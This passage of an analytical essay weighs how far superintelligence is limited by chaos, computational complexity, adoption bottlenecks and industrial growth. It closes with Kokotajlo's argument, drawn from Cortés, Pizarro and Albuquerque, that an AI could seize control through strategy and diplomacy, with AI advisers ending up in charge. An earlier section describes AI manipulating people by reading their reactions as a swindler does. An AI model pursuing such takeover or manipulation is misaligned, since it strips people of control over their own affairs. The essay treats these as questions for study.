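In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle at one instant. He wrote that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that such an intellect would need perfect measurements, which nobody can make. In many systems, a nearly perfect measurement gives a nearly correct forecast only for a short time, after which the forecast is worthless no matter how intelligent the forecaster is.

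### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's measurements of today's weather contain an error ε₀, and errors double every d days. After t days the error is

ε(t) = ε₀ · 2^(t/d)

If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, it lasts for

T = d · log₂(E/ε₀)

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that forecast errors double every 1.5 to 2.3 days or so in several AI weather models, in line with older estimates. If the doubling time is two days, halving the starting error extends the forecast by two days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days, and a million times more precisely adds about 40. Heninger and Johnson call these "logarithmic returns". Better thinking can extract more from the measurements, but it can't supply information they don't contain.

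The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this formula implies, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how a tiny error in a stormy region scrambles the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The error then spreads outwards, and after about two weeks it has changed even the largest weather systems. Suppose that each time forecasters halve the size of the details they measure, they extend the forecast by half as much as the time before. If the first improvement adds five days, all of them together can never add more than 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days. This is why meteorologists speak of a limit of about two weeks, rather than just diminishing returns.

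That limit comes from simulations and simplified theory, so it is less certain than a theorem. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge it in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from the recorded conditions of 2020, compared its forecasts with what happened, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

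Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the weather that followed. Many of the adjustments must also have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults, because the error fell by at most 21 per cent when Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a second AI model. Selz and Craig found that none of the six AI models they tested, including GraphCast, reproduces the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically realistic way, so these models are poor evidence that forecasters could overcome that growth.

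### Better forecasts within the limit

Forecasts can still improve a great deal within the two-week limit. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model, published in *Nature* in August, that predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. At the previous rate of progress, that gain would have taken about a decade. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, and it produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute.

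Independent checks mostly support the company's account. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September the model's errors in predicting the paths of that season's storms were up to 30 per cent smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, with the biggest gain at five days. The model only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. Chalumeau and Renard (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the same kind of model located 90 per cent of the storms of 2025 more accurately than Europe's leading physics-based system. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western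 Florida Panhandle, as it did.

Scientists once thought it impossible to forecast the weather from past data alone. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) recall an estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed the forecaster would wait until the whole atmosphere nearly repeated an earlier state, then predict that the same weather would follow. AI models needed only about 40 years of records because they learn patterns that recur in different combinations.

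Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models do well partly because their training data leave out small, fast events. The models learn how thunderstorms usually affect the larger weather without having to follow each one, and so they avoid the errors that grow fastest. The researchers tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model that learned from all of them forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than one that had seen only the slow ones, at longer intervals. They also ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, a real forecasting model. The version that moves ahead a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one that moves an hour at a time managed only 2. (Some of that loss may come simply from taking 24 times as many imperfect steps.)

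More observation also helps forecasting. *WeatherNext 3* presents a successor model that takes in recent satellite data and learns from weather-station readings, which earlier AI models did not use directly.

### Steering what you can't predict

An agent that wants a particular outcome may not need a long forecast. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, where nobody can predict where the ball will go after a few bounces, but a good player can react quickly and aim away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Similarly, someone trying to control the weather would have to keep measuring it and adjusting the intervention each day.

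Frequent correction makes the problem much easier. If errors double every two days, they grow by about 41 per cent in one day. An agent that can remove 30 per cent of the deviation each day can therefore hold it roughly steady indefinitely, even though it could never have forecast the whole period. In the 1980s NASA's engineers used this kind of sensitivity to send ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel, past the Moon several times and on to a comet. Small pushes at the right moments had large effects on its path.

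The agent still needs enough force to change the outcome. A mature hurricane releases heat many times faster than all the world's power stations generate electricity, so no one could stop it by force. A small push days earlier might divert it, but the agent would have to know which push to make, and the limit on forecasting applies to that too.

Another option is to make the system simpler. A farmer who can't predict rain can irrigate, and a chip manufacturer that can't predict dust can build a sealed room. Much of engineering replaces something unpredictable with something that behaves the same way every time. The difficulty is then in building rather than predicting, and building takes materials and labour.

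Chaos rules out stories in which a superintelligence plans a long chain of events from one small act. In AI Impacts' version, a machine says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, and the eventual result is factories building deadly nanomachines. Somewhere along the chain, the outcome would depend on something nobody could predict. The human brain may be one such thing, because chaos in networks of neurons can make a forecast useless in less than a second. AI Impacts infers that even a superintelligence might find it hard to manipulate people by simulating them. But a machine could do it without a simulation, as a swindler does. He watches his victim's face, changes his story when she looks doubtful, and tries somebody else if she walks away.

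### Proved limits and supposed ones

Computing also has limits, and mathematicians can sometimes prove exactly where those limits are. Several results from late 2026 show how much difference a proof makes.

One example is multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which takes up most of the computing in today's AI systems. The method taught in schools needs about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. By splitting large grids into blocks and repeating the method, he lowered the exponent from 3 to log₂7, or about 2.81. Later researchers lowered it to about 2.37. Many expected it to reach 2, the lowest possible value, since writing down the answer already takes n² steps.

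They were wrong. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of 2.25 and then proved that no method can have a lower one. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two grids with a million rows and columns each now takes about 3.2 × 10¹³ steps instead of 1.7 × 10¹⁴, roughly a fivefold saving. An exponent of 2 would have saved a further factor of thirty, but the proof rules that out at any level of intelligence. People can still add computers, accept approximate answers or use shortcuts for special grids, such as those that are mostly zeros.

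The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965 programmers had used a method that takes about n log n steps for n samples, and most people thought this was as fast as possible. But in October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated methods that were very slightly faster, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The following month the company proved that the minimum, in the standard mathematical model of such calculations, is about n√(log n), according to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026). For a million samples, log₂n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the speedup could be at most about 4.5 times, and constant factors might cancel it.

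In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern partly proved the old limit by showing that a method needs n log n steps if it multiplies only by numbers of limited size. His theorem is still true, so a faster method has to break that condition. Like Shannon's limit on telephone lines, the theorem applies only to the problem as stated.

AI systems have also proved new limits on computation. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof about the permanent, a sum computed from a grid of numbers. For a 2-by-2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is almost the same, ad − bc, and computers can calculate it quickly even for large grids. The proofs show that no method, including any that a superintelligence might devise, can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson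 discusses the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

Claims that a superintelligence could not solve some problem because it is "computationally hard" usually rest on unproven assumptions. Most assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Nearly all experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. Some claims rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems from both companies have produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis.

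### The limits that remain

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence.

| Limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Physics | Nothing carries information faster than light. Erasing information costs energy, and a given amount of matter can compute only so fast and store only so much. |
| Real time | If nobody can simulate an experiment accurately enough, it has to run at the world's own speed. |
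| Handling matter | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and making the others takes time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance | Measurements are never exact, and incomplete knowledge limits both prediction and control. |
| Complexity | Some problems have solutions that would take far too many steps to find. |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. |

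The energy limit on computation is extremely firm, but very far away. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A code-breaker who tried every possible 256-bit key, erasing just one bit for each, would need about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, more than two trillion times what the Sun will emit in its lifetime. But this rules out only trying every key on a conventional computer. It does not rule out a mathematical shortcut, which is what a superintelligence would look for.

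Limits from complexity theory usually concern the hardest cases and exact answers. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem. Sixty cities allow about as many routes as there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet Keld Helsgaun, a Danish computer scientist, found a route through 1.9 million real towns and cities that is provably within 0.05 per cent of the shortest, a difference that would matter little to a delivery company.

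### Chess without a queen

Even where no theorem applies, greater intelligence might bring little advantage if people already understand a field fairly well or have more resources. Ted Sanders, of OpenAI, has used chess to argue this. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero taught itself the game in less than a day without studying human games. It could beat any grandmaster, and probably all of them working together. But it found no secret way to win. It rediscovered openings people had played for centuries, and experts can usually see the point of its moves. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program.

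Sanders expects a superintelligence's advice on running a factory or designing a fusion reactor to be better than ours but recognisable, because the same physics and economics would apply to it as to us.

He also estimates how much material could make up for AlphaZero's skill. Chess players have ratings, and a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

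points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Sanders puts AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a grandmaster at 2,500, so the grandmaster should score about 0.003 points per game. He takes a pawn to be worth about 200 rating points, and a queen is worth nine or ten pawns. Without its queen, AlphaZero would therefore play like someone rated about 1,500, and the grandmaster should win almost every game.

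Early matches with ordinary chess programs suggested that a much smaller handicap might be enough. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, with 45 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. It gave him a different small advantage in each game, such as an extra pawn, and won by only 2½ to 1½. In 2020 it played six rapid games against the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each without one of its knights, and lost 5–1.

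These programs mostly chose moves as if their opponents would find the best reply. That is a poor policy for a player who starts in a losing position and can win only if the opponent errs. Volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, have since trained versions for handicap games that avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated. A version that starts without a knight has beaten grandmasters in blitz games with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. The version without a queen beats most club players at that speed and sometimes a grandmaster, though a grandmaster with an hour to think should still win.

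So Sanders's prediction probably holds for slow games, but his arithmetic makes the queen's value look more fixed than it is. That value depends on how well the stronger player exploits mistakes and how much time the weaker one has to avoid them. Skill can replace a surprising amount of material, but not all of it, because no player can beat a king and queen with a lone king.

The usual reply to Sanders is that chess is a closed game people had studied for centuries before computers arrived, while the world is far richer, with too many options to list. A reader of his essay pointed out that machines' play looks more surprising as games get richer. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe surprises nobody, and AlphaZero's chess is mostly familiar, but Go programs changed how professionals play. In 2016 AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake.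 If the trend continues, machines should surprise us more in the real world than they did in Go.

The reply weakens Sanders's comparison, though its trend covers only three games, all with fixed rules. His forecast is plausible for paperclip factories, because people understand them about as well as they understand chess. It is much less reliable for biology or computer security, where researchers keep finding things nobody had anticipated.

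### What human experts can tell us

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala asks where people become good at prediction. Sotala accepts that the limits to prediction are real but points out that humans may be nowhere near them.

In his account, expertise consists largely of mental models that people build through practice. He retells the story of a firefighter whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The firefighter didn't know what was wrong, but he had a strong sense of what a kitchen fire should be like, and this room was too hot and too quiet. He felt uneasy enough to order everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, which he hadn't known existed.

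People can build such models only if they find out whether their judgments were right. In a 1992 comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Sotala cites, weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and test pilots performed well, while stockbrokers, parole officers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts performed badly. A weather forecaster faces the same kind of question every day and learns the answer the next morning. A parole officer may wait years for an answer, and never learns what the prisoners he kept inside would have done if released.

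People may therefore predict poorly in a field either because it is inherently unpredictable or because they have had too little feedback. A superintelligence would do little better in the first case, but in the second, a machine that could follow a million parole cases might do much better. Philip Tetlock's research on world politics found evidence of both. In his forecasting tournaments, which began in 2011, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days away, so most people were forecasting much less accurately than was possible. In his earlier research, however, experts' forecasts five years ahead were little better than chance.

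The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-range work. According to AI Impacts, they cite Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at long-term strategy. AI Impacts doubts this, because leaders may be chosen partly for charisma, and because finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world is itself hard. The Swedish data also cover only the human range of ability, so they can't show what a mind far outside it would gain.

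## How fast does a discovery change the world?

The economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a line quoted in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* In 1990 the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. He argued in *The Dynamo & the Computer* that electricity had been just as disappointing at the same age.

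Thomas Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879 and had power stations running in London and New York by 1882. Yet in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share reached half around 1920. Devine (1983) puts it at 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. Manufacturing productivity began to rise rapidly only in the 1920s.

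In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners built multistory factories to keep the shafts short, and they arranged machines by how much power each needed rather than by the order of the work. All the shafts had to turn even if only one machine was needed. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, and productivity "barely improved", according to History News Network.

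The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then have a single floor, with the machines arranged in the order the product needed them, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. Workers who made more decisions needed more training and different contracts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the productivity surge after the First World War largely to this new kind of factory, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

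A better engineer could have designed the single-storey factory in the 1890s, because it required no new discovery. But David thought the delay came mainly from owners who had no reason to scrap buildings that still worked. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. It finds that electrifying brought large gains, but that many owners still didn't do it, partly because they lacked finance or a power supply. Getting these would have helped those owners much more than greater intelligence.

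### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor make the modern form of this argument in "AI as Normal Technology". They separate AI methods (such as language models), applications (such as a program that helps people write code), and adoption, each of which moves at its own pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) further divides adoption into two parts. Individuals have to learn to use a tool, which takes time but is fairly predictable. Organisations and laws may also have to change, which is much less predictable because many people must agree. American air traffic controllers, for example, still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

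Developing a product can also require slow learning from real-world experience. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which practised against itself for a few hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars. After about twenty years of work, Waymo's cars still didn't carry passengers on motorways or in snow when the essay appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect the world slowly even if it improves quickly, because most of the obstacles are outside the AI system, which cannot remove them by redesigning itself. This argument is convincing for obstacles such as obtaining a hospital's licence or expanding a city's power supply. It is less convincing for reorganising a company, which consists largely of planning, explaining and persuading, because a superintelligence might be very good at all three. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to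 improve themselves.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, warned engineers not to expect too much from computers with many processors, because some steps in a calculation have to wait for others. Jones's equation for a laboratory is a version of this law, which applies to any process in which only some of the steps get faster. If a share p of the original time goes on steps that become s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

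1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a company takes 100 days to bring out a product, 80 for design and 20 for safety approval. If AI makes design a thousand times faster, design takes 0.08 days, or about two hours. The whole process then takes 20.08 days, so it is about five times as fast. Speeding up design further could save at most another two hours.

The law also shows why early electric motors were disappointing. They improved the power supply in factories where the layout of the work was the bigger problem.

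### More code, few more programs

Software is a good place to look for such bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a detailed record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The study combined the public record with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026.

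Developers who adopt AI may be keener or busier than those who don't, so a simple comparison would mislead. Demirer and his colleagues instead matched each adopter with a developer from one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The two had been similarly active over twelve weeks in the same season of their respective years. Before adoption, the two groups' activity followed the same trend. The researchers also ran the same test on programming tools without AI to check that the method didn't produce large effects by itself.

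The study covers three generations of AI: programs that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three on each stage of the work.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
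| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The researchers think that most of the gain disappears because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code could not make up for missing human effort at all, and in their model any value below one puts a ceiling on the gain. If human effort at the next stage stays fixed, even unlimited code can multiply that stage's output by at most

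(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which output at that stage initially rises for each 1 per cent more code. If θ is 0.5, the ceiling is about 1.26, a gain of 26 per cent.

Demirer and his colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps appeared, but the total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet, and the data can't show which.

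The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie, and it measures quality only by ratings and downloads. It counts each release once, whether the release contains one improvement or fifty. The fall from 180 to 30 per cent is good evidence that more code doesn't bring a proportional increase in finished programs, but the gain to users could be larger or smaller than 30 per cent.

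### Penicillin and bombers

Adoption can be much faster when a government wants it badly enough. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but for more than a decade almost nobody tried to turn it into a drug. In 1940 a team at Oxford showed that penicillin cured infected mice. American manufacturers made about 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. They had learned to grow the mould throughout deep tanks instead of on the surface of shallow trays. Pfizer, which already knew a good deal about fermentation from making citric acid, opened the first large plant of this kind in March 1944 in a converted Brooklyn ice factory.

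American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Ford began work on its bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941 and promised a bomber an hour, a rate it didn't reach until 1944.

These programmes show that much of the usual delay is a matter of choice. The government guaranteed sales, paid for many of the factories and stopped the production of private cars, which freed workers and machine tools. Yet Ford needed three years, even with money, political support and some of the world's best production engineers. A superintelligence might have avoided many of Ford's mistakes, but it would still have had to pour the concrete and make the tools, and it could have commanded the national economy only if someone had given it that authority.

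### Software needs no new factories

A new AI model can reach every existing user on the day of its release, whereas electric motors had to be shipped to each factory by rail. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40 per cent of American employees were using AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. The internet took about five years to spread as far as AI had in two, and electricity took more than thirty years to spread from American cities to farms.

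Narayanan and Kapoor object that "deployment is not diffusion". Access to a tool shows little about how much people use it, or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan also reports in his slides that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

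They also criticise a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, because it mostly counts curious people trying something new. A year later, they say, it had apparently reached only 200 million. That slowdown didn't last. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. Curiosity alone can't explain so many people coming back every week, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them have changed how they work, since it counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone who has rebuilt a business around the chatbot.

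### Bottlenecks move

Amdahl's law assumes the process stays the same after part of it speeds up. In 1988 John Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories, pointed out that people with faster computers usually run bigger problems. The slow part of a calculation often grows little as the problem gets bigger, so it becomes a smaller share of the work. On a machine with 1,024 processors, his group ran enlarged problems more than a thousand times as fast as one processor could have.

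People also shift their effort to whatever is slowing them down. In the example of the 100-day product, safety approval takes up nearly all the remaining time once design is fast, so the company has a strong reason to work on it. If approval falls from 20 days to 10, the whole process becomes about ten times as fast as it was originally, instead of five. Demirer and his colleagues acknowledge that developers would shift their time this way, and say they left this out of their formula for simplicity.

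Some delays could be removed with little more than a decision. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because they had to publish notice of the meeting at least 15 days ahead. The trial itself was much harder to shorten, because volunteers had to catch the disease before anyone could tell whether the vaccine prevented it.

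So when one part of a process speeds up, the five-times limit is a good guide to what happens soon afterward, but not once people have had years to rebuild the rest. Likewise, the electric motor brought great change only after owners stopped using their shafts and built new factories.

### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a much larger change. They begin with research, and use a standard economic model in which technology A improves at a rate of

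g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

where S is total research effort and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In the long run g settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year.

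Fitting a century of such progress into ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI systems start out collectively matching human researchers, and AI research effort then grows fivefold a year. After ten years it has grown by a factor of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, which in the model gives more than three centuries of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and growth in the scenario still easily exceeds it.

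The result depends on how much extra researchers can add by working at the same time. If each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress, the same ten-million-fold increase barely produces a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that their case is then no longer clear, especially since ideas would also be getting harder to find.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about industry depends on robots as well as researchers. At present, a company that buys more machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If AI-controlled robots could do almost all skilled physical work, factories could make robots, the robots could build more factories, and they could keep doubling in number. They illustrate the speed with an automated factory that builds a copy of itself in two years. If three-quarters of such factories are making more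 factories, their number grows by 75 per cent every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

They also estimate how soon a robot might pay for itself. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and runs nearly all the time, covering the hours of five workers who each earn $50,000 a year. It does $250,000 worth of work a year and, even after electricity and repairs, earns back its price in less than six months. If its owners spent all the proceeds on more robots, the number of robots could double about twice a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to fruit flies, which can double their total weight in under a week, as evidence that physics allows much faster copying.

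Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replaces these illustrations with data. He uses the US government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the equipment each one owns. He assumes that machines can do all the work and that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. If the economy put everything it made into growth, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it put in half, output would grow by 50 per cent a year and double in about 20 months. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, presents roughly annual doubling as a result that holds even under heavy regulation.

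The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few spare machine tools to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

Binder replies to both of the main objections. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, they could move to it from the other nineteen, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Amdahl's law still sets a ceiling, but it is high enough to allow enormous growth. On slow adoption, he thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and that a few years' delay is "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050.

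The calculation shows that shortages of steel, copper or machine tools need not hold growth to a few per cent a year. But it assumes that machines will be able to do all the work in mines, building sites and repair shops, which is the step sceptics doubt most. It also assumes that owners will want twice as much industry every year. Airlines gave up on faster aircraft when passengers preferred cheap tickets, and demand for more industry could be lacking too. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to create that demand, which is plausible for weapons and computer chips.

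A delay of a few years also matters for power, because four years is long enough for a rival to copy a design or for a government to take over a factory.

### What would separate the two sides

Today's productivity figures can't settle the dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that productivity took a long time to rise after the arrival of electricity, so we would expect a long lag even if AI does transform the economy. Large numbers of users don't settle it either, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that software reaches people quickly.

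Better evidence would come from the late stages of work, such as releases and actual use. If newer AI tools increased these nearly as much as they increase the amount of code, the human bottleneck in software would be easing. So far it has eased only a little. Line-completion tools alone raised releases by 10 per cent, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 per cent.

Those who expect rapid adoption also think very capable systems will solve their own deployment problems by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. Researchers could check this by measuring how long companies take to reorganise around AI when AI agents plan and carry out much of the change. If the time falls from years to weeks, electric motors are a poor guide to AI adoption. If it falls in advertising but not in hospitals or power companies, the remaining delay probably comes from law,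 liability and equipment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The figures to watch for the industrial forecast are the share of work in robot factories that robots do and the time it takes to build a new factory or power station. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that building one takes one to three years, excluding permits, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in ten months. Binder's four-year doubling of electricity generation would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. If generation were still growing by only a few per cent a year five years after machines became able to do nearly all human work, his model would have left out something important.

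## Has a technical lead let a few people control many?

Power over nature is different from power over people. A company whose factories doubled every year would soon be very rich, but nobody would have to obey it. Bosch's converters made ammonia as long as the chemistry worked, but people who face a new weapon can resist by hiding, forming alliances or buying the same weapon. Whoever wants to rule them also needs some of them to cooperate as soldiers, tax collectors and bodyguards.

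The histories of cables, dyes and rockets are therefore only indirect evidence about control. Better evidence comes from small groups that used a technical lead to try to rule much larger ones.

### Five hundred men and thirteen horses

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues from three sixteenth-century expeditions that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with only a modest advantage.

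Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had perhaps 200,000 people. The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés in, and Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him. The expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city then rose against him, and he escaped with heavy losses to Tlaxcala, a rival state that became his main ally. In May 1521 he began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, and the city fell that August.

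Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He arranged a meeting with the emperor, Atahualpa, ambushed his attendants and captured him. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. He then killed Atahualpa and ruled through puppet rulers, although Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. He captured Goa and Malacca, two of the richest ports in Asia, but he failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success when he says that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513.

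Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this kind of thing before and their opponents hadn't. He later tested this idea by writing down predictions and then reading a long history of the conquests. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* he reports that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

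He concludes that an AI system might take over without godlike technology, and perhaps without any new physical technology. It could start with a tiny share of the world's resources and little knowledge of the world, and it could win while competing with other AI systems, just as the conquistadors won while fighting one another. One group of people with AI advisers could defeat another and the advisers could end up in charge, so the war might not look like humans against machines.

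The conquests show that a small lead can sometimes be enough, but not that the lead can come from intelligence. There is no reason to think that Pizarro was cleverer than Atahualpa. Kokotajlo suggests that an advantage in intelligence might have the same effect as an advantage in experience, which is plausible for a machine that has read every history of every coup. Reed's argument about missing examples raised the same question of whether reading is a good enough substitute for practice.

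### Disease, allies and steel

Kokotajlo's readers objected that smallpox and other European diseases were the main cause of the conquests. He replied that Albuquerque had no such help, and that disease can't explain victories against such long odds. If defenders outnumber attackers by 10,000 to 1 and disease kills nine in ten of them, the survivors still outnumber the attackers by 1,000 to 1. His critics answered that a state that loses most of its people also loses its commanders and its harvests, so its strength may fall by much more than its population. For a while Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three history books.

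The timing partly supports him. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after Cortés had entered the city and fled, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. But the story that he had ruled Mexico through a captive emperor before the epidemic comes largely from Cortés himself. *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), by the historian Matthew Restall, argues that Cortés invented much of it.

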